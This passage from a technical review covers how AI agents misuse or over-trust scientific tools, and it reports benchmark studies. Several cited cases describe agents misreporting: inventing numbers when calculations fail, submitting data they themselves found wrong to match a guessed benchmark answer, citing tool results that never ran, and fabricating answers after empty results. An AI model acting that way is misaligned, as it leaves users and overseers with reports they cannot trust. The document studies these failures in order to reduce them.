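| Task deviation | `charge` is 0 for acetate | The request lacks a value, or the documentation gives the wrong data type |
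| Specification mismatch | `charge` is "minus one" | The documentation gives the wrong data type |

Strict mode prevents hallucinated names, missing required arguments, and values of the wrong type. The model can still deviate from the task by specifying an unrequested solvent or a wrong charge, or by choosing the wrong one of two sample records.

To find the causes, Xiong and colleagues collected 600 correct trajectories for each of four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. They then changed the input in 15 ways and compared the new arguments with the original ones. Six of the changes affected the tool's documentation, four affected the user's request and five affected the output of an earlier tool.

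Removing one detail from the request hurt performance the most. Without it, the models deviated from the task in 42–59% of cases, usually by making up the missing value. They did better when the request still implied the value, as "Japanese" implies the language code `ja`, or when another tool could supply it.

When the documentation gave the wrong data type for an argument, 20.5–24% of calls broke the specification, and no other change raised that figure above 7.3%. Hallucinated names stayed below 4% whatever the researchers changed, so they attribute them to the model. Changes to earlier tools' output generally did less harm, but GPT-4o-mini left out information in 9.5% of cases when that output was malformed.

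The differences between causes are more reliable than the individual rates. GPT-3.5-Turbo deviated from the task in 19% of cases even when the only change was the naming style of the fields in a tool's output, such as `geneName`. Much of that probably comes from variation between runs or strict scoring. These models are also several generations old, and the tools were web services, not scientific software.

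Usage examples in a tool's documentation can matter more than argument descriptions. With Qwen2.5-Plus, removing the examples led to task deviations in 17.8% of cases, compared with 7.8% for removing the descriptions of required arguments. The difference was smaller for the other three models. Documentation for a rarely used tool may lack both examples and argument descriptions.

### Rare and specialised tools

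There is little direct evidence on rare tools. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, compared six ways of planning the analysis of satellite images, all using GPT-4o-mini. The agents only wrote plans, which were ordered lists of tools, and did not run the tools. The researchers labelled as rare the 20 tools that appeared least often in the benchmark's reference plans, between one and eight times each.

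Each plan received an F1 score, which here combines the share of the reference's essential tools that the plan included with the share of the plan's key tools that appeared in the reference.

| Method | How it plans | No rare tool (926 tasks) | One rare tool (68 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthAgent | Chooses specialised sub-agents layer by layer | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Debate | Three agents criticise one another's plans | 0.57 | 0.53 |
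| AFlow | Follows a workflow learned from 248 other tasks | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Plan&Execute | Writes the whole plan at once | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step in a single answer | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning and choosing a tool | 0.38 | 0.33 |

All six methods did worse when the reference plan contained a rare tool. AFlow's performance dropped the most, probably because its workflow was optimised on common tasks and put the same four image-processing tools into practically every plan. Only two tasks needed more than one rare tool, which is too few to interpret.

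With only 68 tasks in the rare group, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. A tool counted as rare can also be familiar to the model. Reading a database counts as rare because only five reference plans include it, yet GPT-4o-mini used that tool 565 times with ReAct.

Some reference plans are questionable too. A language model wrote the questions to fit existing tool sequences, and some fit poorly. One question asks which neighbourhoods in Manhattan have the worst access to green space. Five of the six methods chose `evaluate_green_space_distribution`, a tool from the rare list that suits the question. The reference plan consists only of searching the web, selecting and downloading satellite images, and extracting their metadata. So the analysis partly measures agreement with unusual answers, and it can't show how well a model handles a tool it has hardly seen in training.

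The same study supports narrowing the choice of tools in stages. EarthAgent first picks an expert for the field, such as agriculture, then the image analysis, and finally the data preparation. Each sub-agent has its own tools. On a sample of 70 tasks, removing this hierarchy cut F1 from 0.62 to 0.39. The drawback is that EarthAgent tends to plan too much. It listed 17 tools for the question about green space.

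*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the tools and tested whether having specialised ones helps. Its 621 questions cover medicine and biology, finance, maps, video, the web and combinations of these, and it provides 77 tools. The designers rewrote each question until their own web-search agent could no longer answer it, which should have favoured the specialised tools.

On average, the specialised tools hardly helped. GPT-5 answered 38.2% of the questions correctly with web search and 38.6% with specialised tools. GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, went from 20.6% to 21.5%. GPT-5 gained 10 points on video and 7 on maps, where the tools return data that web pages seldom contain, but lost about 10 points each in medicine and finance.

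This may be partly because the specialised tools replaced web search in the single-field tests, so an agent answering a medical question had biomedical tools but could no longer search for background. The medical test also had only 83 questions, so GPT-5's loss there amounts to eight answers, and GLM-4.5 gained 7 points on the same set. The study shows that adding a database to an agent's tools doesn't guarantee better answers, but it doesn't establish that biomedical tools make agents worse.

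The types of error varied with the design of the tools. Models made wrong calls more often in medicine and in the combined tasks, where the tools have more arguments. They chose the wrong tool more often in finance, which has 29 tools, and in the combined tasks. Du and colleagues also found that most calls ran successfully but returned nothing useful for the question. GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may use the same tools better.

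### Training on perturbed examples

Roboticists often train a controller in simulation while varying textures, masses and friction at random. This is called domain randomisation, and it makes the real world more likely to fall within the range that the controller has practised on. Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to tool calls in a method called ToolRL-DR:

1. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and the public code of ToolRL, an existing method for training models to call tools.
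2. They replaced ToolRL's 4,000 clean training examples with 3,984 perturbed ones, spread evenly over the 16 types that affect wording, available tools or metadata. They left out run-time errors, which can't be written into a fixed example because they occur only when a tool runs.
3. During training, the model wrote several calls for each example, and a program gave each call a reward *r* for the correct tool name and arguments. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the calls with one another. Call *i* receives the score *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*), and training makes calls with a positive score more likely.
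4. They used 79 of the examples to choose the final version of the model and tested it on the benchmark, whose 199 tasks were not in the training data.

The comparison model had the same starting point and training code but learned from clean examples. Accuracy on unchanged tasks was nearly equal, at 64.3% for ToolRL-DR and 63.8% for the comparison model. On perturbed tasks, they scored 46.3% and 40.4%. The drop from misleading metadata shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points, but the drop from duplicate tool names did not shrink.

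The performance drop caused by run-time errors unexpectedly shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the model's training included no such errors. A second version, trained on roughly half clean and half perturbed examples, improved just as much on these errors.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a greater readiness to retry, and the failures fit that account. The comparison model failed in 808 of the 1,194 runs with an error. In 380 of these it wrote only text, often suggesting that the user try again later, and in 428 it made a wrong call. ToolRL-DR failed in 702 runs, with about 240 text-only replies and 462 wrong calls. The training therefore led to about 140 fewer text-only replies but about 34 more wrong calls. This is a clear gain on the benchmark, but it may not be worthwhile in a laboratory, where a message that the tool has failed is often safer than a wrong call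 that runs.

A further experiment measured how well training on some kinds of perturbation carries over to another. The comparison model correctly answered 18.8% of the tasks with misleading metadata. Training only on changes to wording and available tools raised this to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included misleading metadata raised it to 30.3%. Training without misleading metadata therefore produced a little over a third of the full improvement.

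### A laboratory's own tools

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an unfamiliar tool. A laboratory could do so by testing an agent on the same requests with the same program and documentation, once under the program's usual name and once under an invented one. If accuracy falls under the invented name, the agent has been relying on what the model learned about the program in training, and it will probably do even worse with a new in-house tool.

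Training like ToolRL-DR might help because it rewards models for using a tool's description instead of relying on its name, and the description is the main information a model has about an unfamiliar tool. But the method has only been tried on one small model and general tasks, and it can't supply a fact that the documentation omits. The perturbations used in training also never made the result depend on a rarely used argument, as it does on the multiplicity for oxygen.

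Most laboratories don't train their own models, but they control their tools' documentation. The evidence supports including correct data types, worked examples that cover an unusual case, and a note on when not to use the tool. The harness can also check some arguments against the input. A molecule's total charge follows from its SMILES string, so a short program could reject a charge of 0 for `CC(=O)[O-]`. A similar check on the multiplicity works less well. Oxygen has an even number of electrons, which rules out a multiplicity of 2 but allows 1 and 3, so the model or the chemist still has to know which is right.

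## Tool runs that finish but give invalid results

When a scientific program runs to the end, this means only that it could read its input and finish its calculation. With most software, the user must judge whether that calculation suited the molecule, rock or instrument being studied. An agent takes over that responsibility, and when the input is unusual, even a well-formed call can return an invalid result without an error.

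### The oxygen molecule

Fourteen of the 16 electrons in an oxygen molecule form pairs with opposite spins. In the ground state, the other two occupy separate orbitals of equal energy and have parallel spins, so the multiplicity is 3. PySCF, a widely used quantum chemistry package, sets the number of unpaired electrons to zero unless the user specifies otherwise. For oxygen, this default forces the last two electrons into the same orbital.

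The program starts from a guess at the orbitals, calculates the forces that the electrons exert on one another, improves the orbitals, and repeats until the energy stops changing. It usually converges even with the wrong number of unpaired electrons, because it optimizes the orbitals for the number it is given and doesn't test whether another number would give a lower energy.

Spectroscopy shows how large the error is. Oxygen's two lowest excited states, neither of which has any net spin, emit light at about 1,270 and 762 nanometres when they return to the ground state. Dividing 28,591 by a wavelength in nanometres gives the energy in kcal/mol, so the two states lie above the ground state by

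28,591 / 1,270 ≈ 22.5 kcal/mol and 28,591 / 762 ≈ 37.5 kcal/mol.

Putting both electrons in one of the orbitals gives an equal mixture of these two states. The calculated energy is therefore roughly the average of their energies, which is about 30 kcal/mol too high. The exact error depends on the method, but even the lower state is more than 20 kcal/mol too high, and the usual tolerance is 1 kcal/mol.

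The result still looks plausible because the error changes the total energy of an oxygen molecule, around −94,000 kcal/mol, by only 0.03%. Burning hydrogen releases about 116 kcal per mole of oxygen, but a calculation with the wrong oxygen energy gives about 146. A chemist might recognise that figure as wrong for hydrogen, but would have no measured value to check against for a compound that nobody has burned before.

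A more accurate method may not help, because it can converge on a better energy for the wrong state. A second run with a multiplicity of 3 would expose the error, as would a stability analysis, which tests whether breaking up the electron pairs lowers the energy.

### Time steps, fitted models and units

Molecular dynamics programs simulate moving atoms in short time steps, usually one or two femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) uses the time step to distinguish three grades of error. If the user asks for 2 femtoseconds and the agent sets 1, the results remain valid. At 10 femtoseconds, the simulation crashes immediately. At 3, it runs to the end but distorts the thermodynamics, so this error can be more dangerous than the larger one that causes a crash. Simulations of many interacting quantum particles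 have a similar setting, the bond dimension, which limits how much entanglement the program can represent. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) lists a bond dimension that is too small among the causes of wrong results that raise no exception.

Many tools also contain constants that their developers fitted to measured data. Such a tool has a validity range, the set of inputs for which its results can be trusted, but it will usually return a number for any molecule it can read. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that had to find the energy released when ethylene glycol dinitrate dissolves in water. One method gave −5.54 kcal/mol and a more elaborate one gave −0.54. The agent estimated about −5.6 from what it could recall of the compound's vapour pressure and solubility. It also found that the second method's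 non-electrostatic term, which contains fitted constants, contributed about +7.6 kcal/mol. It chose −5.54, and the measured value is −5.73. Both calculations finished normally, so an agent that ran only the more elaborate one would have been about 5 kcal/mol off without knowing it.

Unit errors cause similar problems. In another task from the same study, a conversion program wrote a simulation box about 65 nanometres wide for an insulin molecule, ten times too wide in each direction. The next program accepted the file, and the error was discovered only because the simulation ran out of memory. The agent then corrected the box.

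Missing data can look like a measurement. Lu (2026), in *TADI*, built an agent for questions about oil and gas wells in the North Sea. The drilling records use −999.99, −999.25 or −9999 where a value is missing. Suppose a drill advances at 20 metres an hour in 99 readings, and the hundredth is missing. An average that includes the code is

(99 × 20 − 999.25) / 100 ≈ 9.8 metres an hour.

That is a believable drilling speed, and about half the true one.

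### Crucible Bench

Liu and colleagues built Crucible Bench to test whether agents get valid results from real chemistry software. The benchmark has 1,078 tasks from 18 published datasets, covering molecular design, synthesis, simulation and the analysis of measurements. Agents use 75 specialised tools through the Model Context Protocol, along with general tools for running Python and handling files. Each task has a limit of 10 to 100 tool calls. Quantum chemistry tasks also have a computing time limit of 5 to 30 minutes.

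The graders are programs with fixed rules, not language models. The table shows what they require and how the 14 models scored.

| Task | Number | Requirement for full credit | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule | 163 | Meets every constraint, or "null" if that is impossible | 0.26–0.63 |
| Plan a synthesis | 100 | One of up to ten routes is identical to the patent's | 0.03–0.31 |
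| Choose reaction conditions | 150 | One of up to ten sets matches the recorded one | 0.25–0.45 |
| Predict a yield | 50 | Within 10 percentage points | 0.14–0.26 |
| Turn a written procedure into a protocol | 100 | Right components, amounts, conditions and steps | 0.63–0.72 |
| Optimise a reaction | 50 | Finds the best yield within the experiment budget | 0.20–0.46 |
| Calculate an energy | 70 | Within 1 kcal/mol | 0.19–0.81 |
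| Predict hydration energy or acidity | 70 | Within 1 kcal/mol or 1 pKa unit | 0.24–0.80 |
| Calculate a reaction barrier | 35 | Within 2 kcal/mol | 0.40–0.83 |
| Run or analyse molecular dynamics | 20 | Passes the checks on the output files | 0.13–0.65 |
| Identify a structure from spectra | 150 | First choice has the right connectivity | 0.23–0.59 |
| Interpret instrument data | 120 | Right crystal phases, or value within tolerance | 0.36–0.70 |

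GLM-5.3 had the highest overall score, 0.545, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning the lowest, 0.302. Without tools, they scored 0.239 and 0.148. Tools at least doubled every model's score, and the stronger models generally gained more from them. The models date from 2025 and 2026 and are mostly open-weight. None is a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably do better.

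Some of the low scores also reflect strict grading. A workable synthesis fails if it differs from the route in the patent. In yield prediction, answering 83% every time would score 0.26, which no model beat. The simulation tasks are a fairer test of validity because each has a reference value. About 78% of the failures on these tasks were numbers outside the tolerance, and for most models, more than half of those numbers missed by less than twice the tolerance. All 14 models gave wrong answers on some quantum chemistry tasks even though every calculation had finished and computing time remained.

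### Expectations, invented values and ignored checks

Liu and colleagues identify three recurring patterns in the agents' errors. In the first, agents give a general expectation more weight than the details of the case. GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction in the presence of an isoxazole, a compound that might disable the catalyst. The model considered this possibility, dismissed it as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. For reactions with measured yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the measured value. Chemists mostly publish reactions that work, which may be why every model's average prediction was too high.

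The second pattern is reporting values that the calculations do not support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations to compare two shapes of a molecule, but the tool rejected four of them because they would have exceeded the computing budget. The model replaced the missing results by scaling a correction from the other shape and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. MiMo-V2.6-Flash used its whole budget on a computationally demanding calculation that never finished. It then estimated a reaction energy of +7.0 kcal/mol from general chemical reasoning, when the reference value was −4.8. The verifier rejected both numbers, but a colleague who saw only the numbers would not know that the agents had guessed them.

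A calculation can also finish without supporting the value the model reports. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to calculate the energy barrier for a hydroxide ion attacking fluoromethane. Quantum chemistry programs build orbitals from a fixed set of mathematical functions called a basis set. A negative ion's extra electron spreads far from the nuclei, so the basis set needs wide, "diffuse" functions that calculations on most neutral molecules don't need. The model chose a common basis set that lacked them, although the tool listed one that had them. All three main calculations finished, but they gave −12.7 kcal/mol instead of −2.7. The model had used up its remaining computing time when it recognised the weakness, and it submitted the number anyway.

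In the third pattern, agents disregard their own checks. A tool check showed that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's preferred structure had the wrong molecular formula, but the model still ranked it first, ahead of a candidate with the right formula. GLM-5.3-Flash had to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein. It found that the simulation's boundary had split the protein in two, corrected for this and measured movements of up to 0.23 nanometres. It then submitted the uncorrected series, which rose to 2.27 nanometres, because it guessed that the benchmark's answer came from the uncorrected data. That mistake may be partly a product of testing, since an agent in a laboratory has no benchmark answer to match.

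Seven design tasks required molecules that cannot exist under the stated constraints, so the right answer was "null". Agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a constraint could not be satisfied. Allowing agents to give no answer had helped in the study of silent API failures, but it was evidently not enough here.

The impossible tasks came from *MolDesignBench*, a benchmark by Jeong, Ko and colleagues (2026) in which 10% of 2,000 design requests are impossible. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best model succeeded on about 43% of the requests, and not recognising impossible requests was among the main causes of failure. The problem is therefore not limited to open-weight models, although both of these closed models have since had successors.

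### Simulators, instruments and robots

In molecular dynamics, too, agents can run a tool without getting a valid result. In *MDGYM*, Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026) gave agents 169 problems for LAMMPS and GROMACS, two common simulation packages. Each answer had to be within 5% of a reference value. In April and May 2026, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex.

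| Share of problems | Claude Code, easy | Codex, easy | Claude Code, hard | Codex, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ran a simulation | 84% | 98% | 68% | 60% |
| Agent submitted an answer | 33% | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| All values correct | 21% | 21% | 4% | 4% |

Most failures were visible because the agent submitted nothing. Many of these runs stopped on faulty scripts, and the time limit, about three times the length of the reference simulation, left little time to fix them. The gap between the last two rows represents the invalid results. Of the submitted answers, roughly 40% were wrong on easy problems and more than 80% on hard ones. Five human experts who worked on 50 of the systems got 87 of 95 quantities right.

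An agent can run a simulation correctly and still measure the wrong thing. To find the temperature at which a polymer turns glassy, an analyst fits two straight lines to a plot of density against temperature and reads off where they cross. Kumar and colleagues point out that fitting the lines over different temperature ranges gives a different answer from the same simulation. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026) reports that agents tested on MDArena, another molecular dynamics benchmark, could complete individual operations and still fail the whole task because they left out essential steps or checked too little.

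Physics experiments show a similar split. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 37 real measurements as virtual instruments that replay recorded data. Ten agent configurations met 70–83% of the grading criteria for taking the measurement but only 28–46% of those for analysing it. When nine of them were given clean data and only had to analyse it, their analysis scores rose by an average of 26 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46% to 79%. Much of the weakness therefore came from doing the analysis at the end of a long session, possibly with flawed data, and less from a lack of physics knowledge. A language model graded the work, so the exact percentages are less certain than if fixed rules had been used.

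Laboratory robots can complete a transfer but move the wrong object. In early weighing tests in *Labference* (2026), models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements sometimes transferred the wrong standard weight without dropping it. A system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight.

In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) studied agents that set up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage in a simulator called GEOS. One request was to inject 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The agent wrote input files that specified 5 or 10 kilograms per second and no stop. The simulations finished and passed the conservation check because the increase in stored carbon dioxide matched the amount injected, even though they simulated a different injection plan from the one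 requested.

### Range checks and convergence tests

A range check rejects values that are physically impossible or very unlikely. Lu's drilling system discards drilling speeds above 200 metres an hour and rotation speeds above 300 turns a minute, along with the codes for missing data. Such checks need little computation. They would catch a solid with negative density but not the oxygen error, because both multiplicities are legitimate values. They can also discard rare but genuine readings, which an agent for unusual cases needs to keep.

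Taverniers and colleagues tested which defects output checks can detect. They put seven defects into a simulation of fluid flow and rock deformation and switched off the input checks. Five of the faulty simulations crashed or failed the output checks, and two passed. One of these had a negative solid density, which went unnoticed because the output check tested fluid density. In the other, the rock layer that should seal the reservoir had the permeability of the storage rock. That value is normal for rock, so only comparing the simulation with the request reveals the mistake.

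For a fitted predictor, it is useful to check whether the input resembles the data the predictor was fitted to. Chemists often describe a molecule by the set of small structural fragments it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the overlap between their sets, calculated in the same way as the overlap between repeated runs in *BioAgent Bench*. A tool can attach a warning if no molecule in its fitting data is similar enough to the new one. The threshold needs testing for each predictor, because two molecules can share most of their fragments and still behave differently.

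Convergence tests address numerical errors. Many simulations divide space into a grid with spacing *h*, and the result *u*(*h*) approaches a limit *u*\* as the grid gets finer. For a method of order *p*, the error shrinks in proportion to *h*ᵖ, so three runs should satisfy

[*u*(*h*) − *u*(*h*/2)] / [*u*(*h*/2) − *u*(*h*/4)] ≈ 2ᵖ.

A ratio far from 2ᵖ suggests a bug or a grid that is too coarse. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) automated such tests, along with checks that the problem has a well-defined solution and estimates of the remaining error. Silent failures fell from 42% to 1.5% of 134 cases in 12 fields.

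The solver's result, *u*\*, is the solution of whatever equations the agent wrote down. A simulation can converge just as well with an injection rate of 10 kilograms per second as with 2, so convergence doesn't show that the rate is correct. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations that combine heat, flow and chemical reactions, describes a failure it calls confident misvalidation, in which a plausible physical interpretation hides incorrect governing equations.

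Newer models may be better at finding such mistakes in code. In *Solver to System* (2026), agents judged whether simulation programs were physically valid and could run them to check. When Gemini 3.7 correctly rejected a program, it always identified at least one of the corrupted lines, and it made false claims about the code in less than 5% of cases. Running the code could mislead the older Gemini 2.5. When its reasoning mode was off and the code contained misleading comments, it recognised only 25% of the valid programs after running them.

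### Explicit settings and built-in rules

A tool's developer can remove a risky default and require the agent to state a value. The multiplicity then appears in the trajectory, where a reviewer can find it, but it may still be wrong. For oxygen, a safer tool would run multiplicities 1 and 3 and report both energies, which takes about twice the computation. Where defaults remain, the tool can list them with the result. The system of Taverniers and colleagues records every default that its own rules supply, with the reason, but it can't identify choices that the language model made while writing the input file.

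Developers can also move scientific decisions from the model into the tool. In an early comparison, *MDCrow* (2025) gave an agent more than 40 tools made for molecular dynamics, and the agent completed 72% of its tasks with GPT-4o. A language model with only Python and the necessary packages completed 28%. Today's models write much better code, so the gap may have narrowed.

More recently, Taverniers and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added help in stages and ran 20 attempts at each stage, ten on a rising plume of carbon dioxide and ten on a pair of wells. To be accepted, a simulation had to finish, pass the physics checks and match the request.

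| Set-up | Input file has a valid structure | Simulation accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation and examples added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Program also corrects definitions and references | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Program also calculates initial state and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation, the model structured the files correctly but still got the physics wrong, either in the initial state or in the well controls. Results became acceptable only when a program used rules to calculate these values from the properties of the fluid. The same team wrote the rules and the checks, and the rules calculate quantities that the checks examine, so the jump to 20 out of 20 shows that the rules work on these two problems, but not how the system would handle a problem without rules. In a separate test with OpenFOAM, a simulator of fluid flow,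 similar rules raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% for smooth flow and to 60% for turbulent flow.

Lu's drilling system, TADI, applies the same idea to data analysis. Its 12 tools contain about 2,800 lines of drilling knowledge, such as how to recognise drilling phases from changes in hole diameter. The software also converts units as it loads the records, for example from metres per second to metres per hour. The language model, GPT-5.4-mini, chooses tools and combines their results, guided by a 168-line prompt about drilling. Lu argues that the design of the tools matters more than the size of the model, and expects quality to fall severely without the specialised tools or the drilling prompt. Lu did not run the versions without them, so the study doesn't show how much either contributes.

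The quality score that Lu proposes wouldn't settle the question either. It is

EGS = (*M* + *Q* + *S*/6) / 3,

where *M* is 1 if the answer contains a number with a drilling unit, *Q* is 1 if it quotes a dated drilling report, and *S* is the number of the six required sections that are present. An answer that gave the false average of 9.8 metres an hour could score a perfect 1. Lu describes the score as a measure of whether answers cite evidence and not a substitute for judging whether they are correct.

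Built-in rules protect only against unusual inputs that someone foresaw. Taverniers and colleagues knew that their version of GEOS crashes when a request combines a well inside the model with faults that the simulator creates during the run. Their system recognises this combination and refers it to an expert before writing any input. In a case that nobody anticipated, the system may apply a default or leave the choice to the language model, and the problem can pass unnoticed.

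## Using the evidence and recovering from errors

An agent can sometimes notice an invalid result because it contradicts something the model already knows. Suppose the faulty oxygen energy gives 146 kcal per mole of oxygen for burning hydrogen, while the model recalls a value near 116. The agent can accept the calculated number, report the remembered one, or test further, such as by rerunning the oxygen calculation with another multiplicity. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) calls such a contradiction a tool-memory conflict.

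The best choice depends on how reliable each side is. Let *a* be the chance that the model's own answer is right and *b* the chance that the tool's result is right. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers never match, then

P(tool right, given that they disagree) = *b*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ab*).

If a model is right 70% of the time and a tool 95% of the time, the tool is right in 85% of their disagreements. If an unusual molecule lowers the tool's reliability to 60%, the tool is right in only 31% of disagreements, the model in 48%, and neither in 21%. Always trusting the tool works well on ordinary inputs, but when the two disagree about this molecule, it would usually give the wrong answer. The model would probably be less reliable on such a molecule too, which makes further testing more valuable.

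### Trusting the tool too little or too much

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested whether models use a correct tool result that contradicts what they probably remember. The benchmark has 1,000 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool, and in 250 it should answer directly. Soni distinguishes four failures:

- **Tool skip:** the model answers without making a valid call.
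- **Result ignore:** it calls the tool but doesn't use the returned data.
- **Output fabrication:** it adds invented details, such as a filing date that the tool never returned.
- **Unnecessary tool use:** it calls a tool for a question that needs none.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Fabricated output | Called an unneeded tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
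| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 scored highest of the 19 ranked models. On tasks that required a tool, the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B was not calling it. GLM-4-9B, which Soni left out of the ranking, never made a valid tool call, yet some of its answers cited a tool by name and gave a plausible value, so someone who read only the answer would assume the tool had run.

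Each label came from a vote among a set of fixed rules and two language models. Their agreement was moderate to good (a Fleiss kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Grok-4.3 would have scored 80.7% under the rules alone. The larger limitation is that the tools in this benchmark are always right, so a model that accepts every tool output gets full marks.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested the opposite case by altering correct tool output. For 300 arithmetic problems, they multiplied or divided each number that a program returned by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. They also planted plausible false answers in web search results and false claims in document summaries written by a second model. On average, 14 models repeated the false content in 35.5% of cases for code, 68.0% for search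 and 40.1% for summaries. On items the models had answered correctly without tools, the rates were still 33.5%, 56.4% and 26.8%.

GPT-5.4-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B took both tests. On Soni's ToolFailBench, they ignored a correct result in only 3–5% of the tasks that required a tool. But when given false results, they adopted them in 61–72% of cases for search and 20–49% for code output. Much of their apparent skill at using correct results may therefore be deference to whatever the tool returns. Stronger models did somewhat better. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false answers, and the rate was still 33–40% on questions they had answered correctly without tools.

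Deferring to a search result can be sensible because a model's memory goes out of date, but that doesn't justify the errors on fixed facts. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results.

Many agents noticed a problem with a tool's result but used the result anyway. In runs that ended with a false number from the code tool, two Qwen3 reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of runs and wrote down the right value in 64–73%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user. Agents in Crucible Bench similarly disregarded their own checks.

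The way a result reaches the model also seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues put the false code output in the user's message, six models adopted it in 1.8% of cases, compared with 40.2% when it came from a tool call. The two set-ups also differed in which tools the model could use, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, a harness could easily try passing a surprising number to a fresh model call as a claim to check.

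Other studies report more mixed results. In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that interpret images, a wrong tool result overturned a correct prediction in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The tools made these errors on their own, and the agent could look at the image again. In mathematics, by contrast, *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning contradicted the tool, the model kept its own conclusion more than half the time.

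Giving a model tools can lower its accuracy. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B web search, code and file tools for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 44.9% to 39.9% for the 8B model and from 53.5% to 47.0% for the 32B model. They attribute the loss to indiscriminate searching that overrode correct knowledge. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the 8B model scored higher both ways, but it still did worse with tools (45.5%) than without them (50.0%).

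An empty result can also mislead an agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compared three faulty tool replies at the same point in the same tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable.

### Evidence in longer investigations

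In a real investigation, an agent has to combine many results, most of them correct. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as a molecular dynamics simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, it has to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing colours and precipitates, which a program calculates from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited, so the agent can't try everything.

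In 68% of the analysed trajectories, the agent gathered evidence but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without testing it. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

These percentages come from labels assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read each trajectory in short overlapping pieces and marked hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates and commitments. It then linked related steps, such as a test and its hypothesis. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for fixed patterns, such as evidence that is never used in a later conclusion.

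On a sample of 25 trajectories, human experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with the model on 95.7%. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and an expert had revised the instructions until the labels matched that expert's own reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models under study. The labels cover only what an agent wrote down, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it, as could an agent whose graph was missing one link.

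The 68% is also not an error rate, since unused evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82%), where the agents performed best, and least common in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so it's unclear how far 26% falls short. Labelled notes from human chemists on the same tasks would give a useful comparison.

The consistency results don't depend on the labels. For identifying ions and for working out molecular structures from spectra, pass^k fell below 0.05 within four to six attempts. Since pass^k can't be lower than the share of tasks an agent always solves, the agents could reliably solve fewer than one in twenty of these tasks.

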